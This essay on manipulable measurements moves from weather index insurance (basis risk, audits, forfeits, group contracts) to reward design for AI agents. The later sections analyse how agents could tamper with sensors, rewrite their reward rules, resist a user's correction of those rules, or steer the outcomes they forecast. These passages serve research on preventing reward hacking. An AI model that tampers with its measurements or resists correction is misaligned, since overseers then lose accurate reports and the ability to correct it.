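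A limited right of correction would be a reasonable compromise. The policy could treat each index as provisional for 60 days after publication and allow changes only for documented faults, such as a blocked funnel or a cut wire. An independent body would rule on errors in either direction, because an insurer also has an interest in finding fault with dry gauges. After 60 days the index would become final, though the insurer could still pursue anyone who had tampered with it.

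This would probably have caught some of the false readings from the spring of 2017, since technicians had found much of the damage by April. It would not have helped with tampering from 2015 that nobody reported for a year. Even when a fault is found in time, the corrected figure has to be estimated from other stations, because a gauge covered by a cake pan doesn't measure the rain.

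## Reducing basis risk without making the index movable

Even a well-guarded rain gauge can't show whether a particular farmer's maize survived. The weight of her harvest would show this, and her planting date or a photograph of her field would help, but she can affect all three. Economists have proposed several ways to address this problem, most of which gain accuracy by giving the farmer some influence over the measurement.

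### Better formulas from weather and satellite data

The safest way to reduce basis risk is to use data that the farmer can't change and improve the formula that converts it into payouts. Neural networks, which fit flexible formulas to large amounts of data, can pick up patterns that a seasonal rainfall total misses, such as a hot week that harms the crop only during flowering. *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (Boonen, Li and Quan, 2025) uses them to design payouts for soybean losses in Iowa. A convolutional network, which accounts for the order of the readings, produced smoother payouts and less basis risk than a standard network. Smoother payouts probably also make tampering less tempting. But the study assumes a single insurer, and the better formula raised that insurer's profits, so farmers may not receive the full benefit.

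Satellite formulas still leave a large mismatch between payouts and losses. Kenduiywo, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the quality of remote sensing products for agricultural index insurance*, compared 24 satellite indices for livestock insurance in northern Kenya. They scored each one by how much of the benefit of perfect insurance it would give herders. The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.5, and the highest-scoring index did not have the best statistical fit.

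In northeastern Tanzania, a satellite-based formula identified most bad years for rice but badly underestimated the worst losses. Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, asked 323 farmers about their yields from 2003 to 2012 and divided the area into ten insurance zones. The formula used satellite measures of greenness and plant growth, along with fixed differences between zones, and explained 42 percent of the variation in average yields. In 25 cases a zone lost more than 5 percent of its normal yield, and the formula misclassified only three of them as good years. Four of the 25 losses exceeded 25 percent, but the formula put none of them above 20 percent.

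The researchers suggest that rice responds to drought by producing less grain while keeping its leaves alive. Such a field looks fairly healthy from space. If they are right, a better formula for the same images may not help much, because the missing grain hardly shows in them.

### Two-level triggers

An insurer can also measure average yields over a smaller area, such as a village, and use a larger area as a safeguard. Ghada Elabed and colleagues proposed a contract of this kind for cotton growers in Mali in 2013. It pays only when average yields are low in both the village and the surrounding district. The district trigger can be fairly lenient, so that a badly hit village qualifies even if the district as a whole has only a mildly bad year.

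Suppose a village has 50 equal farms, each with a $50,000 crop, and the policy pays each farm $500 for every 1% of normal yield that the village average falls below the trigger. One farmer who neglected her crop would still lose far more than she gained. But if the average is already below the trigger and all 50 farmers let half their crops die, each loses $25,000 and collects an extra $25,000, so the village as a whole has no financial reason to save its crops.

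The district trigger limits this problem to years when the district is also doing poorly. If the district contains 100 such villages, one village that lets half its crops die lowers the district average by only half a percent, which is too little to turn a good district year into a bad one.

The drawback is that a village gets nothing if hail flattens its crops in a good year for the district. The insurer could cover more such losses by making the district trigger easier to meet, but villagers could then influence their payout in more years.

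### Insuring the gap

A buyer can also keep the index policy and add a second one that covers part of the gap between the index payout and the actual loss. Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, analyse this combination for buyers such as an insurance company seeking cover for the claims it pays. They find that if the index policy has no transaction costs and its payouts correlate positively with losses, the best choice always includes some of both policies. This result depends heavily on what each policy costs to arrange.

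To see the advantage, suppose a farmer loses $50,000, the index pays $20,000, and a gap policy pays half of the remaining $30,000. She receives $35,000 in total. An ordinary indemnity policy would have to cover 70 percent of her loss to pay as much. Now suppose she could have rescued $5,000 worth of maize by working harder:

| Insurance | What she gains by rescuing $5,000 of maize |
|---|---|
| Index policy only | $5,000 |
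| Index policy plus 50 percent of the gap | $2,500 |
| Indemnity policy covering 70 percent | $1,500 |

Gap cover weakens a farmer's incentive to work, but less than an indemnity policy that pays the same amount. It also brings back the assessor, whose visit may cost too much for a small farm. An insurance company already keeps records of its claims, so gap cover probably suits an insurer better than a small farm.

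### Inspecting only when farmers dispute the index

Flatnes and colleagues propose inspecting crops only when farmers request an audit because they think the satellite index has missed a large loss. In the audit, someone harvests sample plots and weighs the crop to estimate the zone's average yield. If the audit finds such a loss, the insurer covers both the loss and the cost of the audit. Otherwise the farmers pay for the audit. A pilot in Ethiopia used a similar arrangement, and confusingly also called it gap insurance.

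Because the audit measures the whole zone, one farmer has little influence over the result, but the audit also can't correct a loss on her farm alone. It leaves overpayments in place too, since nobody requests an audit after receiving too much.

The rule for when to audit matters because every audit adds to the premium. In the simulation, the satellite index alone left farmers with a shortfall equal to 79 percent of what a policy based on true zone yields would have paid them, after premiums. Audits reduced this to 43 percent when each cost 10 percent of the sum insured and farmers requested one only if the index was off by more than 10 percent of normal yield. If farmers requested audits for every small error, the audits could cost more than they were worth.

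The simulation predicted that 36 percent of farmers would buy the policy with audits. The prediction for the satellite index alone is 22 percent in the paper's abstract and 27 percent in its introduction. Only 16 percent were predicted to buy a policy that measured every zone's yield every season, because of the cost. These predictions rely on farmers' memories of old harvests and assume that farmers know their zone's average yield exactly, so nobody requests an audit by mistake.

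UC Davis's *Innovations in Index Insurance* warns that frequent audits would undercut the savings from using an index. In Mozambique and Tanzania, insurers added the estimated cost of the extra payouts to the premium.

### How large a forfeit must be

If an inspection can lead to a payout for one farm, the insurer also has to deter false claims. Suppose a false claim would bring in 100, an inspector exposes it with probability q, and the claimant then pays a forfeit F. Lying loses money on average when:

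(1 − q) × 100 < q × F

| Chance of exposing a false claim | Forfeit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 70% | 42.9 |
| 50% | 100 |

A forfeit of 12 is enough when the chance of exposure is 90 percent, but it must be larger than the claim when the chance is 50 percent.

Charging the loser for the inspection, as in the Tanzanian proposal, may not be enough to deter false claims. If an inspection costs 10 and exposes 90 percent of false claims, someone who falsely claims a payout of 100 still gains 1 on average, because they have a 10 percent chance of receiving 100 and a 90 percent chance of paying 10. Cheaper inspections would deter even fewer false claims unless the insurer added a separate penalty.

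The forfeit is also a risk for honest farmers, because inspectors make mistakes. A farmer who has paid a premium of 26, lost a crop worth 100 and received nothing from the index has already lost 126. If an inspector wrongly rejects her claim, a forfeit of 12 raises her loss to 138, and one of 101 raises it to 227. If inspectors rejected one genuine claim in ten, disputing would still be worthwhile on average with either forfeit, but a cautious farmer might not risk the larger one, and a farmer whose crop had just failed might be unable to pay it. More accurate inspections are therefore better than larger forfeits, as long as they don't cost too much.

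A forfeit can't prevent moral hazard. If a farmer stops weeding and her crop fails, her loss is real, and an inspector who measures it perfectly will approve her claim. To refuse it, the inspector would have to establish why the crop failed, which index insurance was meant to avoid.

### Farmers' photographs

An insurer could ask each farmer to photograph the same part of her field every week from planting to harvest. The pictures would show hail damage, some pests and late planting, none of which a rainfall index can show. Nobody would have to visit the farm.

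But the farmer can influence what the pictures show. Neglected maize may look much like drought-damaged maize. A picture of 20 square metres might also represent a whole hectare, so she could ruin one five-hundredth of her crop and claim for all of it. An insurer could make tampering harder by choosing new spots at random and giving her little notice. It could also accept only pictures taken in its own app at the right location, which would make it more difficult to submit an edited image or a photograph of a neighbour's dead maize.

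Photographs would be safer if insurers used them only to decide which disputed claims to inspect. A misleading photograph could then waste an inspector's time, but it couldn't cause a payout on its own.

### Contracts for groups

Carter and colleagues recommend selling index insurance to institutions such as cooperatives, which would divide each payout among their members. The weather would still determine the total, so a member who exaggerated her loss couldn't make the insurer pay more. Any extra she received would come from her neighbours, who can see her field.

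Many villages already share losses informally. Carter and colleagues cite research from northern Mali in which misfortunes often struck single households but had little effect on what those households consumed. A group can therefore correct some of the errors that an area-wide index can't. But if the index misses a drought that ruins everyone, the group has no payout to share.

Sharing losses creates moral hazard within the group. *The impact of index-based insurance on informal risk-sharing networks* (Boucher and Delpierre, 2013) models farmers who pool their individual losses but can't control one another's risk-taking. In a group of ten that pools everything, a farmer who loses $10,000 on a risky seed bears only $1,000 of it, and the other nine bear the rest. Each member therefore takes too much risk, so the group does better by pooling only part of its losses.

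In their model, selling index insurance to individuals leads the group to share even less, because farmers who feel protected against drought take more risks. Selling the policy to the group reverses this effect. The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and it assumes that members always make the transfers they promised. In a real cooperative, the chair's relatives might receive more than their share, and Carter and colleagues stress that the group needs credible rules for dividing the money.

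### How much weight to give manipulable data

Several of these remedies use data that people can change with some effort or expense. Ignoring such data wastes information, but relying on them as heavily as their past accuracy would justify encourages people to manipulate them.

Manipulation harms accuracy mostly when some people find it easier than others and the insurer can't tell who they are. If every farmer exaggerated her loss by $1,000, the insurer could subtract $1,000 from each claim.

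A simplified example shows what follows. Let L be a farmer's true loss and g her readiness to exaggerate, both measured as differences from the average. The insurer gives her report a weight w, so her payout rises by w for each dollar she reports. The more weight the report carries, the more she exaggerates:

report = L + w × g

payout = w × report

If L and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared difference between loss and payout is:

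(1 − w)² + w⁴

| Weight on the report | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0: ignore the report | 1.00 |
| 0.59: the best weight to commit to | 0.29 |
| 0.68: where repeated refitting ends up | 0.32 |
| 1: the best weight for honest reports | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 on farmers' reports gives perfect payouts when nobody exaggerates, but once payouts depend on the reports, farmers exaggerate and that weight does no better than ignoring the reports. The best weight is 0.59, but the insurer has to keep it fixed. At 0.59, farmers exaggerate less, so an analyst studying their reports would conclude that 0.74 fits better. If the insurer adopts 0.74, exaggeration grows again. Repeated refitting eventually settles at 0.68, where the error is larger than at 0.59.

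Frankel and Kartik's result that a decision-maker should commit to relying less on manipulable data rests on the same reasoning. Their slides, *Improving Information*, contrast organisations that can make this commitment, such as Google with its search rankings, with competitive markets such as lending, where lenders tend to use whatever weight best fits the data they see. An insurer is somewhere in between, because the policy fixes the payout scale for a season but the insurer may be tempted to refit it before the next one.

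### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested a related approach in Kenya, where apps grant small loans based on how people use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to learn the lenders' formulas. The researchers retell a case in which a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), by the same researchers, updated the analysis and revised the results.

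The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app made random offers, such as 3 shillings (about 3 cents) for each text message sent in the evening. Their responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour.

In the researchers' model, changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½ × c × d² cents, so someone who earns b cents per action changes it by b/c actions a week. The value of c was about 0.035 for sending texts and about 0.48 for making calls, so a payment of 1 cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls.

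The team then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. It aimed to match each payment to the person's actual income or other characteristic. For some participants, the team used a standard formula fitted to unrewarded behaviour, and for others a robust formula that allowed for how people would respond. It also randomly varied whether participants saw the formula.

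High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard income formula deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust formula deducted only about 0.1 cents, because texting is easy to change. The robust formula reduced the payment for outgoing calls much less, from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics, measured as the root mean square difference between the payment and its target.

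| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard formula was slightly more accurate than the robust one until money depended on it. Disclosing the standard formula raised the error by 23 percent compared with keeping it secret. Disclosing the robust formula instead gave an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard formula.

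But neither formula was accurate. The disclosed robust formula had a typical error of $4.13, more than its average payment of $3.54. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so in the unrewarded weeks a flat payment to everyone would have had an error only about 1 percent larger. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage after disclosure was within the margin of error. The experiment is better evidence that the standard formula deteriorates than that the robust one is good enough to use. Each offer lasted only a week, while real borrowers might have months to learn.

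Few insurers could run such an experiment for every variable. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also asked people how they would respond to different payments (online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The cost of sending more texts, as estimated from their answers, was about a hundred times too high. Even so, the model's predicted error for income was $3.64 with a disclosed formula based on the survey, $3.59 with one based on the experiment and $3.88 with the standard formula. A rough idea of which behaviours are easy to change may therefore provide much of the benefit, although nobody tested the survey-based formula with real payments.

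### Deciding whether to add a variable

Before adding a variable to an index, an insurer should ask how much accuracy the variable will add once payouts depend on it. The insurer can't learn this from past data if people had no reason to manipulate the data at the time. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, suggest judging each candidate formula on the data people would produce in response to it, but their method requires knowing what manipulation costs.

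Refitting a formula after people have responded to it is not a reliable substitute for anticipating their response. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The error in use fell to about 1,500 after one refit, then returned to about 4,200 after a second. A formula that anticipated the response had an error of about 7.

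A pilot with real payouts is the most direct test of a change to the index. Suppose a drought policy counts rain from the same date for every farm, and the average mismatch between payout and loss is $6,000. The insurer is considering using each farmer's own planting date instead, which she would either report after the season or have to register when she plants.

| Planting date used | Average mismatch |
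|---|---|
| Same date for everyone | $6,000 |
| Farmers' dates from old surveys, when no money depended on them | $4,000 |
| Date reported after the season, in a paid pilot | $6,500 |
| Date registered at planting, in a paid pilot | $4,500 |

Farmers who report their planting dates after the season can choose whichever date makes it look driest. The index then becomes less accurate than it was without planting dates, even though the dates look very useful in the old surveys. Farmers who must register at planting can't do this because they don't yet know how much rain will fall. The insurer should therefore use registered dates if the $1,500 improvement is worth the cost of collecting them, and should reject dates reported later.

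To measure the mismatch, the insurer needs to know what farmers in the pilot really lost. It could inspect a random sample of farms and promise that the results won't affect anyone's payout, so farmers have no reason to distort them.

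## Why a reward must be movable by the agent's work

An insurer running a pilot hopes to find that nothing the farmers do changes the index, but a reward that an AI agent's actions cannot change would be useless.

### What each payment is for

Insurance moves a risk from the farmer to the insurer and should otherwise leave her farming unchanged, so the ideal index is one she can't influence at all. A reward is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so it has to depend on what the agent does. Suppose the designer of the office cooling agent replaced the wall thermostat, which the agent can fool, with a reward for low temperatures at the nearest airport. The agent couldn't cheat, but on any given afternoon it would get the same reward whether it cooled the office, heated it or switched itself off. Training wouldn't teach it to cool the office, and early on would probably reinforce whatever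 the agent happened to be doing on cool days.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and pays according to a result that also depends on luck. He showed that adding a second signal to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that the result doesn't. For example, if a natural disaster destroys a crop, the farm workers shouldn't be held responsible, because the loss gives no information about how they worked. Economists call Holmstrom's result the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in research on moral hazard.

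Unlike index insurance, indemnity insurance has to balance relieving the policyholder of risk against giving her a reason to take care, because her care affects what the insurer pays. Holmstrom shows that the best accident policy then includes a deductible, a part of each loss that she bears herself. If her care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is indifferent to risk, a deductible alone is enough.

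A reward must also enter the agent's decision, because otherwise it has no effect, as Su (2026) proves in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. Su also tested two language models on 60 tasks in 240 runs and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources such as computation to the agent raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This second result is weak evidence about incentives, since extra computation would help even a system that didn't respond to rewards.

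### A model with three routes

A small model shows how strongly a designer should reward an indicator that the agent can move in the wrong ways. Let a be the amount of intended work, b the amount of side action and m the amount by which the agent changes the measurement. All three raise the indicator equally:

indicator = a + b + m + noise

The reward is β times the indicator. The agent's costs, in time, energy and computation, are a²/2 for work, k_b × b²/2 for side actions and k_m × m²/2 for measurement changes. A small k means that a route is cheap. The agent does more of each activity until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which gives:

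a = β, b = β/k_b, m = β/k_m

Only the work has value to the designer, at one per unit, but the time and energy that go into the other routes are still wasted. The reward is just a number, so it isn't a cost. The net value is therefore:

net value = β − (β²/2) × (1 + 1/k_b + 1/k_m)

A stronger reward produces more work, but waste grows with the square of β. The net value is highest when:

β = 1 / (1 + 1/k_b + 1/k_m)

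At that point it equals β/2. The noise drops out because the agent can't affect it.

| Unwanted routes | Best β | Work | Side actions | Measurement changes | Net value | Net value if β stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| k_b = 1, k_m = 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| k_b = 1, k_m = 0.1 | 1/12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.04 | −5.00 |

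With the best β, the indicator rises by exactly 1 on average in all three cases, so a designer who looked only at the indicator couldn't tell whether the agent was doing all the work or a twelfth of it. If the designer leaves β at 1 in the last case, the indicator rises by 12, but the agent's activity does far more harm than good. In general, a β more than twice the best value is worse than having no agent.

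Closing the easiest route helps most. If the designer in the last case made the measurement impossible to tamper with, the best β would rise to 1/2 and the net value would rise sixfold, from 0.042 to 0.25. Closing the side route instead would raise the net value only to 0.045.

### What happens as agents become more capable

Greater capability is not a problem in itself. If an agent becomes twice as efficient at everything, so that all three costs halve, the best β stays the same and the net value doubles.

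Problems arise if the unwanted routes become easier at a faster rate than the work does. Suppose the designer starts with k_b = k_m = 1, then switches to an agent for which work is half as hard and changing the measurement is a tenth as hard. The best β falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Even with that adjustment, the more capable agent produces less net value, 0.154 instead of 0.167. If the designer leaves β at 0.33, the net value falls slightly below zero.

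Whether an agent's ability to tamper with a sensor grows faster than its ability to do the work depends on the task. This seems especially likely for physical work, because cooling an office takes a certain amount of electricity however clever the agent is, whereas finding a sensor's calibration menu takes mostly ingenuity. However, a designer can also use capable systems to find and fix weak points in the sensor before an agent exploits them.

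### Where the model breaks down

The least realistic assumption is that a weaker reward makes the agent try less hard. A human who earns a twelfth as much per unit will work less because effort is unpleasant. But if an AI agent's only objective is to maximise reward, dividing every reward by twelve doesn't change its behaviour, because the same action still earns the most. A smaller β changes the agent's behaviour only if the objective also includes something that competes with the reward, such as a penalty for energy use or unusual behaviour.

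Because the costs are quadratic, a small amount of tampering costs the agent almost nothing, so every agent tampers a little. Real barriers often impose a fixed cost instead. Suppose getting past a lock on the calibration menu costs the agent 1, after which k_m is 0.1 as before. Tampering then earns the agent 5β² − 1, which is positive only if β is above about 0.45. By setting β just below that, the designer can prevent tampering and get a net value of almost 0.25, about the same as if tampering were impossible.

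The model understates harm. In it, unwanted actions are wasteful but otherwise harmless, while in practice a false temperature record might lead a technician to ignore a broken cooling unit. If each unit of change in the measurement did damage worth a tenth of a unit of work, the best β in the table's last case would be zero, meaning the designer would do better not to reward the indicator at all.

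Finally, the designer has to know k_b and k_m. The designer can't estimate the cost of an unknown route, and an agent may find a route that nobody listed, as the evolved circuit did when it picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

### What economists learned from paying people

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derive a formula of the same shape for a worker who dislikes risk. With work worth one per unit and costing a²/2, the best pay rate is:

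β = 1 / (1 + r × σ²)

Here r is the worker's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement. Strong incentives make the worker's pay depend more on luck, so the employer weakens them when the measurement is noisy. According to a footnote in their paper, manipulation can have the same effect as noise if it wastes resources, and the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best incentives are the same in both cases. In the three-route model, 1/k_b + 1/k_m replaces r × σ².

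They mainly discuss work with several parts, some of which the employer can't measure. Rewarding teachers for test scores, for example, might lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whose school caught her in 1989 giving her geography students test answers to improve her own performance rating. Drilling pupils for the test resembles a side route, while leaking the answers is closer to a measurement route.

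If the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract may include no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home contractor who divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and care and courtesy, which she can't. They assume the job is worthless if he takes no care. Any bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed, so a fixed wage is better, even if he doesn't mind risk.

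The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage because he likes his job up to a point. An agent that learns only from reward has no such reason to work when its reward is fixed, but a language model that already follows instructions might still do some. Its operator could tell it to keep the office comfortable and not train it on the thermostat readings. The model would miss whatever it could have learned from the results, but it would not be trained to fool the thermostat.

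Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can encourage a task by restricting the alternatives instead of paying more for it. They find that restrictions on outside activities should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure. Removing an AI agent's access to the calibration menu is a restriction of this kind. Judging by the three-route model, it can help much more than adjusting β precisely.

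Holmstrom's 1979 analysis assumes a worker who dislikes risk, because otherwise the employer could avoid moral hazard by letting the worker bear all the risk. That solution requires basing pay on what the employer actually wants. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something else generally doesn't produce ideal incentives, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. The quality of the contract depends on how the performance measure relates to the employer's goal. The office agent's designer faces this problem, because the goal is for people to be comfortable and the reward can only be based on a thermostat reading.

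### Subtracting the weather

An index that the agent can't move is useless as a reward on its own, but it can make another reward more accurate. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't maintain. That part's failure doesn't reflect his work, but knowing which part failed helps the employer interpret the breakdown. Under the best contract, the repairman earns more if the fault was outside his control.

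Suppose an agent's reward depends on a building's daily electricity use, which varies a great deal with the weather. The designer can estimate how much of each day's use the weather explains, subtract it, and reward the agent on what remains. If the weather index has a correlation of ρ with the noise, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves this share of the noise variance:

1 − ρ² = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

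That is 19 percent when the correlation is 0.9. If outside influences give daily electricity use a standard deviation of 100 kWh, and the days are independent, estimating the average under one policy with a standard error of 5 kWh takes 400 days without the subtraction and 76 days with it.

The multiple of the index that the designer subtracts affects how much variance remains. If the index and the noise vary equally and the designer subtracts the index without scaling it, 20 percent of the noise variance remains at a correlation of 0.9, but at a correlation of 0.3 the variance rises by 40 percent.

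In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen call an influence exogenous if the agent's actions don't affect it. They prove that when the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that depends on the agent, any policy that is best for the second part is also best for the total. The exogenous part adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so removing it can't change which policy is best.

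They tested the method in a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 mobile-network cells. The agent adjusted the signal level at which phones could switch to another frequency band, and its reward fell as the percentage of users with slow connections rose. That percentage depended heavily on how many people were using the network. Their algorithms estimated which influences the agent could not affect, predicted the reward from them, and trained the agent on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. This agent reached its best performance in 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had achieved 73 percent of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

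Subtracting the exogenous part of the reward can also slow learning. If that part tends to be high when the agent's part is low, the two partly cancel, and removing it can leave a reward that varies more. Dietterich and colleagues show that removal reduces the variance only if the variance of the exogenous part exceeds minus twice its covariance with the agent's part. They built a test that violated this condition, and an agent given the correct split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward.

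The agent should still see the weather, even when its reward excludes it, because responding well to the weather is part of the agent's work. On a hot day, for example, it may need to start cooling before people arrive.

The index used for subtraction needs the same protection from manipulation as an insurance index. If the agent can blow warm exhaust air over the outdoor thermometer, the formula will predict higher electricity use and credit the agent for coping with hot weather that didn't occur. Algorithms that use past data to identify influences outside the agent's control could miss this, because an influence the agent hasn't yet learned to exploit looks the same in the data as one it can't affect.

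The subtraction doesn't reduce tampering with the electricity meter either. It removes noise, which has no effect on the best β in the three-route model. A worker who dislikes risk would benefit more. If r × σ² is 2 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, removing 81 percent of the variance lets the employer raise the pay rate from 0.33 to 0.72.

In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) find that the gains from measuring a worker's performance more precisely fall towards zero as the conflict between employer and worker weakens. This might justify paying executives partly for luck. For an AI agent, the gain depends more on how easily it can gather experience. An agent in a simulator can average out noise over millions of trials, but an agent in a real building gets only one summer a year.

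### Drawing the agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of the world an agent could use to raise its reward. It is a network of points joined by arrows. Some points stand for the agent's decisions, some for its reward and the rest for everything else that matters, and each arrow means that one thing can affect another. The office agent's three routes look like this:

- Cooling the whole office → air at the desks → air at the thermostat → reading → reward
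- Aiming one cold vent → air at the thermostat → reading → reward
- Shifting the calibration → reading → reward

Only the first path runs through the air at the desks, which is all the designer cares about. In a diagram of rainfall insurance, no path leads from the farmer's weeding to her payout. An insurer tries to remove every path from the policyholder's decisions to the payment, while a reward designer tries to remove all but the one that runs through the result she wants.

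In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, leaving aside information that can't improve the decision. This condition covers things the agent would benefit from controlling but can't affect, such as the weather. For the agent to use something as a means to more reward, a path must also lead to it from one of the agent's decisions.

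The same paper distinguishes having a reason to control something from having a reason to get information about it. In its example, a system uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a person should eat. Information about how active the person is would help the system, and dirty gym clothes might provide some. But dirtying the clothes without exercise wouldn't make the person fitter, so the system has no reason to do it.

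A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The effect might be tiny or zero. The three-route model partly addresses this by giving each route a cost.

The conclusion is also reliable only if the list of arrows is accurate. Everitt and colleagues mention that a player can make the Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A designer who didn't know this would draw no arrow from the moves to the program that keeps the score, and would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't tamper with that program.

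### Rewards for forecasting

Forecasting is an exception to the rule that the agent should move what it is measured on. A forecasting agent is rewarded for how well its answer matches the outcome, so it should affect the answer but not the outcome. The temperature bets in Paris, which were forecasts with money staked on them, show why.

An AI forecaster might not need access to a sensor, because its answer can change the outcome directly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system whose prediction that a company will go bankrupt causes investors to lose confidence and the company to fail.

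Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p raises that chance to 0.3 + 0.6p. The designer penalises the forecaster by the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This penalty normally makes an honest probability the best answer. Here the expected penalty works out as:

0.3 − 0.2p²

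The forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by announcing that failure is certain. That announcement raises the company's chance of failing from 30 to 90 percent, and the expected penalty is 0.10. A published forecast of 75 percent would have been exactly right, because it would have made the chance of failure 75 percent, but its expected penalty would have been higher, about 0.19.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes an AI system's incentive to influence the outcome it predicts by tossing a biased coin for each question. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets a reward for accuracy. In the diagrams Everitt and colleagues use to analyse the oracle, no arrow leads to the reward after heads, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world after tails,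 so the system never has both a reason to influence the outcome and a way to do so.

This safety has two drawbacks. Only unread answers provide training, so if people read 90 percent of the answers, 1,000 questions produce 100 results usable for training. The system also learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. In the bankruptcy example, it would correctly answer 30 percent, but once people read that, the chance of failure would rise to 48 percent. The method therefore suits questions such as tomorrow's rainfall, which no forecast changes, better than questions about financial panics. It also fails if the unread answers leak, or if the system can trade shares or send messages as well as answer.

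Since 2025, developers have trained language models by reinforcement learning on questions about real events. If the events have already happened, the model's answer cannot affect them, much as if nobody had read it. But a model that can search the web, or that saw the result in its training text, may score well by looking up or recalling the outcome without learning to forecast. Questions about future events prevent this, but the answer could then affect the outcome if people or trading programs act on it.

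### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to design an agent that gains nothing from tampering, however capable it becomes. They distinguish between changing the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, and changing the information that the program receives. The office agent could rewrite the rule "more reward for a lower reading", or it could shift the thermostat's calibration.

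In one example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. If the agent can edit this rule so that rocks increase its reward, it can earn more from the rocks nearby. It would then also gain by preventing the user from correcting the rule.

One remedy for the first kind of tampering is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. A plan to edit the reward function and then collect rocks scores badly, because the current function counts rocks as a loss. This doesn't stop the office agent from tampering with the thermostat, because its current reward function rewards a low reading however the agent gets it.

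For the second kind, the agent can judge plans by their predicted effect on the world instead of on future readings, as Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. The agent then has nothing to gain from shifting the calibration, because its model predicts that the air will stay at 27 °C. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining remedies for the two kinds can leave the agent with no reason for either.

These results cover only tampering with the reward process. The paper explicitly excludes "gaming" a reward function that works as written. If the rule refers to the air at the thermostat, the office agent can still aim a cold vent there. In the three-route model, the remedies close the measurement route but leave the side route open. The results also assume that the agent pursues the objective its designer specified, and the paper does not address whether training produces such an agent.

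A path-specific objective aims to deal with both unwanted routes by giving the agent credit only for effects that travel along approved paths. Suppose the office agent cools the whole room by 2 °C and shifts the calibration by 4 °C, so the reading falls by 6 °C. The designer estimates what the reading would have been with the same cooling and the original calibration, and rewards only the 2 °C of cooling.

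Research on fairness also treats paths separately. The 2019 paper discusses the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Whether that path from gender to admission is fair depends on why the university considers the choice of department. A designer must judge an agent's paths to reward in a similar way. If a vent cools the thermostat and two desks, the designer must decide how much of the effect to count.

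The designer also needs a good causal model to estimate a reading that never occurred, and can exclude only the causal paths that the model includes. An agent that gains nothing from changing the calibration also has no incentive to keep it accurate, so it might still disturb the sensor by accident.

### Basis risk stays put, but proxy error grows

Basis risk can be large, but the farmer cannot increase it for her own benefit. In the earlier example of 100 seasons, the weather determines when the six windfalls occur. If she could choose her seasons, she would choose one of those six every time and collect both the payout and a full harvest. The index would then be wrong in every season, even though the formula had not changed.

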